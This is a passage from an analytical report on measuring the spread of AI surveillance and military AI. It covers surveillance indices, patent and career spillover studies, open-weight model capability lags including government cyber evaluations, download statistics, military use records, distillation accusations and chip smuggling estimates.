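Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, which Carnegie published with the 2019 report, records whether a country uses AI surveillance, regardless of where the technology came from. According to Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the index covers 176 countries, lists the types of technology and their suppliers, and does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful use. It is based on public documents and press reports. Feldstein (2019) counted at least 75 countries using AI surveillance. In his 2022 update, he looked for face recognition, smart cities, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media, and counted 97.

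The rise from 75 to 97 probably reflects both some real spread and three more years of press coverage. The two editions also classify regimes differently, so comparing regime types across them would be unwise. The first averaged three democracy ratings, and the second used the categories of V-Dem, a Swedish research project.

Of the 97 countries in the index in 2022, 52 were democracies. In 2019, Carnegie had already called regime type "a poor predictor" of which countries would adopt the technology, according to *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*. This and the economists' seemingly opposite finding can both be true. A country needs only one system to enter the index, and most rich democracies have at least one, while the economists studied what countries buy from abroad relative to their wealth and other imports.

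The two sources are not independent. The first 313 deals in the trade study came from Feldstein's bibliography, and the team found most of the rest by searching firms he had named. Only 259 of the 1,636 deals (16 percent) came from the wider Capital IQ list. The unrest result is almost the same with Carnegie's deals alone (0.074 instead of 0.073), which suggests that his bibliography held most of the Chinese deals that affect it. If he missed a type of sale, the team probably missed much of it too, so the overlap between the two lists can't show how many deals both have missed.

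Greitens (2020) built her own data set in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, covering Chinese policing platforms from 2008 to 2019. She sets a higher threshold than the other data sets, counting only platforms that combine data and analyse it for the police, so a city that has merely bought Hikvision cameras is left out. This makes her list a useful check on the others, but it covers only Chinese suppliers, so it can't show whether China is unusual. A paper she co-wrote in 2026 found at least 205 police and security agreements between China and more than 74 countries since 2006, according to the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports*. These agreements are not sales, but they could explain why some police forces choose a Chinese system.

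### Evidence on effects, and the dispute over regime type

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) follows Huawei's technology transfers around the world to examine whether imports change how governments behave, a question the trade study leaves open. Using generalised synthetic controls, the researchers estimate how each recipient would have developed without the transfer, based on countries that received none, and compare the estimate with what happened. In autocracies, Huawei technology made digital repression easier, including surveillance, internet shutdowns and punishing people for what they post. The researchers found no effect in democracies, which they note are more likely to have laws that regulate this kind of surveillance.

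The Huawei study has better evidence of an effect than the trade study, but for a different product. Huawei is the world's largest telecommunications provider, and a transfer may be a phone network with no AI in it. The two studies also differ on who the customers are. Stanford's summary of the Huawei work reports that autocracies were no more likely than other countries to receive transfers, and that recipients of Chinese aid were more likely to, whereas Beraja and colleagues found the reverse on both points. The mix of products may explain this, since nearly every government wants a phone network. In an earlier paper, Carter found that autocracies accounted for 81 percent of transfers to Africa, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many African governments were autocratic.

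Other critics doubt that the technology gives rulers as much control as its sellers promise. *AI-tocracy* concluded that buying face recognition reduced later unrest in Chinese localities, but *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that any system for predicting dissent faces a "calibration dilemma". If the police set it to flag many people, they harass the innocent and provoke a backlash, but if they set it to flag few, real opponents escape. Better software would not remove the problem, because genuine threats are rare, people adapt, and officials manipulate the figures. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that someone still has to act on what the cameras record, and police officers can shirk or refuse.

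Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They argue that AI is not simply a danger to democracies and an advantage for autocracies. According to the China Dissent Monitor, protests in China have continued to rise despite the country's surveillance. This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, since there might have been more protests without the cameras. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues also point out that the buyers of Chinese systems range from Myanmar's junta to elected governments in Indonesia and the Philippines. In their view, these governments all have ruling elites that want more control, whatever their constitutions say.

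Carrozza and colleagues' commentary contains no new data, and PRIO's three-year project on the subject has yet to report its main results. The trade study supports part of their argument, since Chinese deals are split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. But Carrozza and colleagues think the danger is greatest in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. China spent decades building its network of neighbourhood committees and local police, and a government without one can now buy part of the capability as a package. Feldstein raised a similar concern in 2022, when he found AI surveillance in 44 of the 67 countries he called swing states. Beraja and colleagues' trade study can't currently test the idea because it puts weak democracies and autocracies in one group. That group could be split using the existing data, but the estimates would be rough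 because there are so few Chinese deals per country.

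## Patents and careers: movement between civilian and military research

Beraja and colleagues could record surveillance technology only when a company sold it abroad. Knowledge also moves between civilian laboratories and arms makers without a sale, for example when an engineer reads a patent or changes employers. Economists call it spillover when one company or sector benefits from research that another paid for. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany looked for spillover between civilian and military research in patents and career histories and found little. Their finding contradicts the common belief that AI passes easily from civilian firms to the military, but it depends heavily on how they sorted patents, companies and jobs into civilian and military.

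### How to read a patent network

Patent applicants have to show what is new about their invention, so a patent cites the earlier patents closest to it. Researchers treat each citation as a sign that knowledge passed from the older patent to the newer one. To build a network, they draw a point for each patent and a line for each citation. They then label each point as civilian or military and count the lines that join a civilian patent to a military one.

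| Patent | Invention | Filed by | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neural network that recognises objects in photographs | Software company | None |
| B | Camera system that sorts parcels | Delivery company | A |
| C | Range-finder for artillery | Arms maker | None |
| D | Gun sight that picks out vehicles | Optics company with mostly civilian customers | A and C |

If we sort the patents by invention, C and D are military, and one of the three citations, D's citation of A, carries knowledge from civilian to military research. If we sort them by company, only C is military. One of the three citations still crosses over, but it is now D's citation of C, and the knowledge flows from military to civilian research.

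Citations are imperfect evidence under either method. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) point out in *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors* that inventors sometimes cite a patent because it is historically important, or because they have to mention related work, without having learned anything from it. Patents also leave out tacit knowledge.

### European and German patents

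Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, applied the method to patents from EU countries between January 2008 and June 2018. They treated one patent class, G06N, as civilian AI, and the two classes for weapons and ammunition, F41 and F42, as military. Their search returned 5,365 patents, but only 724 of them cited other patents. Of the 2,438 citations, 1,890 came from weapons patents, 524 came from AI patents, and 24 were of unknown origin. None linked the AI class to the weapons classes.

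Schmid and colleagues' search was narrow, however. Radar, command software and spy satellites generally fall outside the weapons classes, and many AI inventions fall outside G06N. *Study on the integration of Artificial Intelligence technologies in defense* (Szego, 2023) found that most of the growth in patents combining AI and defence came from G05D 1, a class for controlling the position of vehicles, which Schmid and colleagues did not search.

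They also built a network of companies from the German patents, linking two companies when one cited the other's patent. They counted a company as part of the defence industry if arms made up more than half of its sales, or if it sold more than $840 million of arms a year. When they found no sales figures, they judged a company by its products. Airbus counts as a defence company under the $840 million threshold, although it mostly builds airliners. Such mixed companies are common. According to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), defence accounts for only about 60 percent of revenue on average at the defence groups it examined.

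| Knowledge passed from | To | Links in AI patents | Links in weapons patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian company | Civilian company | 93 | 72 |
| Civilian company | Defence company | 12 | 0 |
| Defence company | Civilian company | 3 | 101 |
| Defence company | Defence company | 1 | 522 |

Schmid and colleagues describe this as almost no diffusion between civilian and military companies, but their AI figures give reason to doubt that. Civilian companies were the source of 105 of the 109 AI links, or 96 percent. Defence companies received knowledge in 13 of the links, and in 12 of those it came from a civilian company. That is about what would be expected if defence companies ignored who owned the patents they cited. The AI citations show that German defence companies filed few AI patents that cited anything, but they do not show a barrier between the two kinds of company, and 13 links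 are too few to settle the matter.

The weapons patents look more closed. No defence company cited a civilian company's weapons patent, and Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, cited its own patents 231 times. Civilian companies cited defence companies' patents 101 times, but some of those citations may have had little to do with weapons. TRW Airbag Systems is among the best-connected companies in the network, presumably because airbags and ammunition both use small explosive charges.

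### One institute, two kinds of project

Knowledge can also move inside a single organisation. Fraunhofer IOSB, a German optics and image-processing institute, has both civilian and military business units. Schmid and colleagues compared 13 of its web pages, flyers and papers, seven on military work and six on civilian work, with the values in the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The military documents, such as a paper on building three-dimensional models of cities from images, put more weight on accuracy, robustness and the quality of information, while the civilian ones, on subjects such as surgery and self-driving cars, put more on explainability and human reasoning.

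Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that 13 documents are not representative. Some of their coding is also doubtful. They counted a paper on self-driving cars as stressing explainability because it mentions the "expressiveness" of a method for planning a car's path, but engineers normally use that word for the range of movements a method can represent.

The institute's surveillance work for both military and civilian customers matters more for spillover. One military paper dealt with drone swarms that watch an area, and one civilian paper dealt with software that interprets the behaviour of groups of people. Colleagues could pass a technique between two such projects in conversation without it appearing in any patent, though the comparison does not show whether they did.

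### Careers

To capture knowledge that people carry with them, Riebe and colleagues searched LinkedIn for people in Germany who had worked for Rheinmetall, Hensoldt or Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, three large arms companies. They took the first 513 of about 1,100 profiles and recorded every job that lasted more than six months between January 2009 and March 2019, a total of 1,926 positions at 113 companies.

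Half of the sample, 257 people, had worked only for defence companies. They averaged 3.24 job changes, compared with 4.02 for people who had held at least half of their jobs in defence and 4.61 for those who had worked mostly in civilian companies. These figures seem to count jobs held rather than job changes, because the overall average of 3.75 equals 1,926 positions divided by 513 people. Riebe and colleagues conclude that defence staff move less and that little knowledge leaks out of the industry.

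Part of this pattern would appear even if defence staff were as mobile as everyone else. Suppose everyone starts at an arms company and each later job has a 70 percent chance of being in defence. Someone with two later jobs has a 49 percent chance of never leaving defence, and someone with four has a 24 percent chance. People with few jobs would therefore be more common among those who never left, because they had fewer opportunities to leave.

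It is also unclear why this movement should be called low, since the other half of the sample had held a civilian job within ten years. The study did not record which way people moved, and its search terms were not limited to engineers or people who work on AI. Movement into defence has probably grown since then. The German broadcaster DW reports that Rheinmetall has been relying on career changers from the car industry. KNDS, the group that includes Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, planned to keep about half of the 700 workers at a train factory and make tank parts there. These are mostly manufacturing jobs, so they are weak evidence about AI.

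### AI in the defence patents of 33 countries

Kouakou and Szego (2024), two economists at ENSTA Paris, measured the mixing of AI and defence differently. *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities* looks for patents that carry both AI and defence codes. A patent for a missile that steers with a neural network could therefore count as a combination even if it cites no AI patent.

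They covered 33 countries with defence industries from 1990 to 2020. For each of 36 AI technologies, they counted how often its code appeared in the same patent as another code. Each count includes earlier years, on the assumption that a country keeps the knowledge it has gained. They then put the counts on a common scale:

rescaled count = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

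If the highest count for a technology were 200 and the lowest 0, a country with 20 would score 0.1. A country's index is a weighted average of its 36 scores, with more weight on technologies that account for more of the variation in the data.

The United States came first by a wide margin, followed by Germany and the United Kingdom. China was in the top ten, although its first patents combining AI and defence date only from 2013. Russia had been filing such patents since 1993 but came thirtieth because its patents covered few AI technologies. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Greece came last. The average index was 0.03, and the highest value any country reached was 0.96.

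Germany's second place is compatible with the Darmstadt study, which found no AI–weapons citations. The average score is 0.03, so a country can rank second with a low score, and the two teams measured different things. The index also does not adjust for a country's size, so it favours countries that file many patents. Still, Szego's earlier study found that defence was one of the first sectors to bring AI into its patents, and that such combinations have become more common, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that military inventors have ignored AI.

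Kouakou and Szego also tried to explain the differences between countries. They used an index of each country's national innovation system, the network of companies, universities and public bodies that produce and use new knowledge. The index adds up five scores, all calculated from patents:

- how far inventors build on patents from their own country
- how many fields the country patents in
- how widely its patents draw on other fields
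- how evenly patenting is spread among inventors
- how old the knowledge is that new patents build on

A country that scored one point higher out of five had an AI–defence index about "7%" higher. With this kind of model, that probably means 0.07 on the index's scale from 0 to 1, which is more than twice the average country's score. The effect remained without the United States. It mattered most whether countries drew on domestic patents, patented in many fields and borrowed from other fields, while the spread of patenting among inventors made no clear difference.

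It is less certain that a better innovation system causes more military AI. To separate cause from correlation, the economists used national research spending and tax revenue as instruments. This assumes that both affect military AI only through the innovation system, but national research spending normally includes military research, which could produce military AI patents directly. Both indices are also based on patents, so countries that patent a lot will tend to score well on both. The French armaments directorate paid for the work, though the economists say the opinions are their own.

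### What patents leave out

Riebe's dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), brings together the patent and LinkedIn studies and concludes that diffusion between the sectors is low, much as earlier patent studies had found. The two studies are not independent, since they come from the same team, rely mainly on German data and sort companies by nearly the same rules. Germany may also be unusual because some of its universities have signed a *Zivilklausel*, a commitment to civilian research.

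Most gaps in patent data would make spillover look lower than it is. Much AI probably doesn't qualify for a European patent, because software must have a technical effect beyond the normal running of a program on a computer. Companies can protect their methods as trade secrets or rent machine learning from a cloud provider. Governments can keep defence patents secret, and an arms maker that builds on open-source code has no patent to cite.

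The data in these studies are also old. The Darmstadt patents end in June 2018, when OpenAI published its first GPT model, and the 33-country data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. More recent evidence suggests much more spillover. ChatBIT and the Pentagon's Maven system both use civilian companies' models, and Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of American ones. A citation network would probably have missed nearly all of this, because nobody has to cite a patent to use a model's output. This doesn't show that the Darmstadt study was wrong about Germany before 2018, but its result is not a reliable description of the present.

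### Dual-use research before the patent stage

Researchers can also look for dual-use work earlier, at the funding stage. In *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, Gao and Ding (2026) used 17,952 funding records from Estonia's national research database, covering 2000 to 2019, to examine whether the language of projects changed after war began in the Donbas region of Ukraine in 2014.

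They started with 5,449 abstracts on war, crises and related technology, and matched each with an abstract on another subject from the same field and year. They turned every text into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase, in which rare terms counted for more. Let p be the average list for the dual-use abstracts, n the average for their matches, and g the list for a project, scaled to length one. The project's dual-use score is

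s = g · (p − n) / |p − n|

A project scores high when its text contains words that are more common in the dual-use abstracts than in the matched ones. A proposal on detecting drones would normally score higher than one on medieval poetry.

After 2014, the yearly average score rose 0.0003 a year faster than before. Over five years that adds 0.0015, or about 18 percent of the typical yearly average of 0.0085. Explicit language about war did not become more common, so a search for military keywords would have missed the change. Computer science gained the most of the eight research areas, from 0.0072 before 2014 to 0.0091 afterwards. But its score did not rise faster after 2014, so the gain may have begun before the war.

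Gao and Ding don't claim that the war caused the change. The trend estimates use 20 yearly averages from one country, and the database leaves out classified defence funding. They also report that the dual-use score rose and fell with the number of conflict events in the previous year. That was one of 32 correlations they tested, and the number of recorded events jumped from 184 to 13,157 in 2018, when they switched to a more detailed database. The score isn't specific to AI and measures wording, which applicants can adjust to please a funder. But the method needs only project descriptions, and a team could adapt it to military AI by choosing different reference abstracts.

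### From one sector to another, or from one state to another

These studies measure spillover between sectors, mostly within countries, so they are a poor guide to proliferation. Kouakou and Szego's index measures what a country's inventors patent, so Saudi Arabia, long one of the world's largest arms importers, ranks near the bottom regardless of what military AI it has bought.

Patent citations cross borders. In the German network, Airbus cites Lockheed Martin, and the US Army is among the best-connected organisations. Researchers could use such links to study which countries' arms makers learn from which others. But anyone can read a published patent, so a citation doesn't show that the reader could build the invention. Even this evidence is missing for armed groups, because they don't file patents and their members are unlikely to disclose their roles on LinkedIn.

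## Measuring the spread of AI models and chips

Open-weight models are easier to study than the knowledge behind patents, because anyone can download one and test it against the best closed models. Researchers can also count downloads, search scientific papers for mentions of the models, and estimate where the chips that run them end up.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time it takes for an openly available model to match the best closed one. An independent analysis by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a formula:

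gap = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the earliest day on which any closed model had reached at least the same score and the day the open model comes out. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best closed model by then, scored 60, so an open model can lag by only a few months and still be considerably less capable than the best closed model available.

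Epoch AI, which keeps the list of notable models, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag as the time since the most recent day when the best closed model was not significantly better.

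This method counts from the end of a closed model's time at the top, which makes the lag shorter than counting from its release. Epoch's table gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 (August 2025), Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 (18 November 2025) and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 151.6 (20 April 2026). If these were the only models and the scores were exact, Kimi K2.6 would have passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch would count from November, when Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5, and get a lag of five months on Kimi K2.6's release day, whereas counting from GPT-5's release gives more than eight. Epoch's lag also grows every day until a better open model comes out. The formula above leaves out this waiting time because it gives a figure only for the day of a release.

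The scores are estimates, so Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. It treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these samples. This test is lenient toward the open model, and noisier scores would make the lag look shorter. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag rose to six months.

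The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023. The rise from three months to four is smaller than the difference that the choice of matching rule makes, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

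Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

### Public tests and private ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, looked much more capable on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report than on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests. It looked about as capable as American models from two months earlier on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but performed like GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's.

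To combine its tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

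The results behind that average vary by test. On three mathematics competitions, whose questions are public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But it chose its tests before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

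CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, and Epoch compared open models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because the leading open models are mostly Chinese. But a strong open model from an American company would narrow Epoch's gap and leave CAISI's unchanged.

### The lag on cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in one dual-use ability, cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

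AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, eight were for experts with more than ten years of it, and the rest were in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

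In the other kind of test, the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated company network. AISI's main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber work even when new. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on long attacks, which must be more than seven months.

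AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. When a model stalls on a network, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. The gap of four to seven months doesn't measure how far open models trail in planning logistics or recognising vehicles, for instance.

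Tests of GLM-5.2 show how much the answer depends on the measurement, even for one model. CAISI estimated its overall level and also judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, though still well below the strongest closed American ones.

| Who measured GLM-5.2 | What they measured | Closed model it resembled | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
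| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) still jointly assessed it as significantly below the newest frontier models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the top open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. In April, closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has ever recorded, which probably explains why the gap was no longer shrinking.

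All these tests measure what a model can do when specialists use it on good computers. According to an August 2025 finding on the same Epoch page, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. This longer delay is probably more relevant for a small police force or an armed group with one good desktop computer. Price matters less, since a full attempt at AISI's network attack cost, at advertised rates, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

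### Whose models people download

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, an American website that hosts more than two million of them. Researchers have counted its downloads in different ways and reached very different totals for China.

Lambert and Brand (2026) follow about 1,500 leading language models in *The ATOM Report*. They count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models between November 2023 and March 2026, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones. China overtook the United States in the summer of 2025. Most of its lead comes from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which has 942 million downloads.

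Longpre, Akiki and their colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs. Their 2025 paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones for 15.8 percent.

In Lambert and Brand's data, the Chinese share is 56 percent. Part of the difference is timing, since downloads of Chinese models grew very quickly after August 2025, but the counting rules matter too. Lambert and Brand count only leading language models and leave out most small specialised ones. Longpre and colleagues include everything, and their ranking credits a repackaged copy to whoever repackaged it. Online groups that compress models to run on ordinary computers accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads,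 and large companies developed many of the models they compress. Crediting the original developer would give a government a better measure of how much the world relies on Chinese models.

Both teams classify downloads by the country where the model's developer is headquartered. Neither data set records the downloader's location, so neither can show that a model reached a particular country, let alone its army. This gap matters more for research on proliferation than any error in the totals.

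The number of downloads is also a poor guide to the number of users. Some software downloads the same model automatically every time somebody tests a program, which inflates the count. Longpre and colleagues found that a popular program kept downloading a small, outdated Meta model that hardly anyone used. To reduce such errors, they count at most one download per user per day and ignore downloads of models more than a year old. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files in their public data, but filter out abnormal spikes in the older figures.

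Undercounting matters more than overcounting for military use. Lambert and Brand point out that an organisation can download a model once, store it on its own computers and never return to the website. An army that ran a model for 10,000 staff on a closed network would add one download to the total. If it downloaded the model from another website, such as China's ModelScope, it would add none.

People mostly download small models. About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the median model in Longpre and colleagues' data had only 406 million parameters in 2025. The models that set the records in lag estimates are usually far larger. The four-month lag and the billions of downloads therefore apply to largely different models, so they are not evidence that billions of copies of near-frontier AI are in circulation.

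### Who builds on open models

Adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it, so counts of adapted versions are somewhat better evidence of use. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the starting point for 10 percent of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. They excluded versions with five downloads or fewer, though spam still distorted the figures for at least one month. The count also covers only published adaptations, and a military that adapted Qwen for its own staff would have good reason not to publish its version.

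Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, gets closer to measuring actual use by searching the full texts of 21 million scientific papers for the names of language models. He then trained a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. The classifier, which was 89 percent accurate in tests, identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 as having used a model.

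He focuses on papers that used a single family of models, reasoning that their authors had to choose one. In 2026, 44 percent of these papers used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. The share using Meta's Llama fell from 12 percent of papers in 2025 to 8.6 percent in 2026.

Authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model that other authors had. For example, if 30 percent of other authors chose open models, about 49 percent of authors at Chinese institutions would have done so. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of papers from Chinese institutions in 2026 used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China.

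That 9.2 percent tempers the download data, which seem to show Chinese models becoming dominant worldwide. Scientists outside China do use Chinese models, but when they use only one family, they choose other open models about twice as often. In papers that compare several families, Qwen appears 62 percent of the time, since a comparison without it would now look incomplete. Scientists aren't representative of users in general or of soldiers in particular. Still, a team could apply Dunivin's method to papers from military institutes in a dozen countries, which would give a more systematic picture of military research with foreign models than the examples collected so far.

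### Military use

Nearly all the public evidence of armies using open or foreign models comes from China, and it varies in how much it proves.

| Kind of record | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ChatBIT, which a military team built on Llama | The team had the model and could adapt it | Whether any unit used the result |
| Purchase notice | A PLA unit's request for a cyber practice ground that works with DeepSeek | The unit wanted the ability | Whether anyone delivered it |
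| Exhibition | Norinco's vehicle with a DeepSeek model on board | The maker could fit the model into a vehicle, or claimed to | Whether an army bought it, and how well it works |
| Official usage figures | The 1.7 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil | Staff used the system | How much it helped them |

None of the Chinese records shows a unit using one of these models in an operation. The best evidence of regular use comes from the United States, where the military buys access to American companies' models and officials often announce how many people have logged on. This difference in evidence reflects which governments publish figures more than which armies use AI most.

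The PLA may still have fielded AI systems, since ordinary units have little reason to publish. It is unclear how much of the recorded activity depended on foreign models. ChatBIT's developers started from Llama when it was one of the few good models they could download. Now that Qwen and DeepSeek are available, a Chinese team would have much less reason to use an American open model. Armies elsewhere may have more reason to use a Chinese one, so their purchase notices and papers would be worth collecting.

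### What laboratories report about distillation

Only the company that sells access to a closed model can see competitors distilling it, so most figures on distillation come from companies that consider themselves its victims.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, although Western politicians worry most about DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to American lawmakers the same month.

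Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgements in these reports about which accounts were fraudulent and which company was behind them. Anthropic also favours tight export controls on China, so the accusation suited its policy position. But it can count only the accounts it caught, and a careful competitor might have escaped notice.

Even a perfect count of exchanges would not show how much ability the other company gained. A few thousand well-chosen answers might teach a model more than millions of routine ones, and a developer might use the answers only to test its own model. The capability lag doesn't show this either, because a short lag could result from distillation, published research, good engineers or all three. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 clearly trails American models on cyber tasks. That fits the view that a distilled model gains only selected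 abilities, but a shortage of computing power or suitable training data would explain the result just as well.

The more telling evidence of proliferation to armies still comes from the PLA unit that trained its own model on GPT-3.5's output, because the researchers described their work themselves and nobody had to infer it from account records.

### Chips and computing power

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and many more to train its own. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are roughly right, and CAISI is right that the two models perform alike, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computing. DeepSeek's model would also fall far below the 10^26-operation reporting threshold in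 President Biden's revoked order. Chips therefore matter more to a country that wants to lead than to one willing to follow several months behind.

The most widely quoted estimate of AI chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Its analysts had no direct records of smuggling, so they relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of particular deals. The range is so wide that the middle estimate is a poor basis for judging whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

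Court cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4 percent of the think tank's middle estimate for 2024, though the periods overlap only partly. Such cases prove that smuggling happened and show how it was done, but their number depends on how many investigators are looking.

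Customs data are of limited help in tracking AI chips, because trade codes put AI servers in the same category as other computers and smugglers lie on the forms. Company accounts can also mislead. Nvidia recorded 18 percent of its revenue for the 2025 financial year under Singapore, but said that shipments there made up less than 2 percent, because customers use offices in Singapore to receive invoices. Anyone who treated the sales figures as deliveries would wrongly conclude that Singapore was one of the world's largest users of AI chips.

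Estimates of computing power by country start from large data centres instead of shipments. In 2025, a group that included Epoch staff used public reports to list 500 AI supercomputers. About 75 percent of the listed computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. But the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have more reason than American ones not to disclose their chips. If the list included 20 percent of American capacity but only 10 percent of Chinese capacity, China's true total would be two-fifths of the American total instead of one-fifth.

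The location of a chip doesn't show who uses it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from chips in a Malaysian data centre, and those chips would count towards Malaysia's total. An army could also rent computing power through a civilian firm. Patents in which Chinese military institutions refer to Nvidia's A100 are better evidence of military use, though they show little about how many chips are used.

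Still, chips are better documented than models. Analysts can put a rough range on how many restricted chips reached China in a year, and prosecutors can name some of the people who sent them. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how many armies or police forces run a downloaded model. This gives limited support to the view that research on the spread of AI lags mainly because the spread is hard to see. The support is limited because the US government has spent years and a good deal of money pursuing smuggled chips, while nobody has made a similar effort to find out who uses open models.

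## Reports from wars, armed groups and misuse investigations

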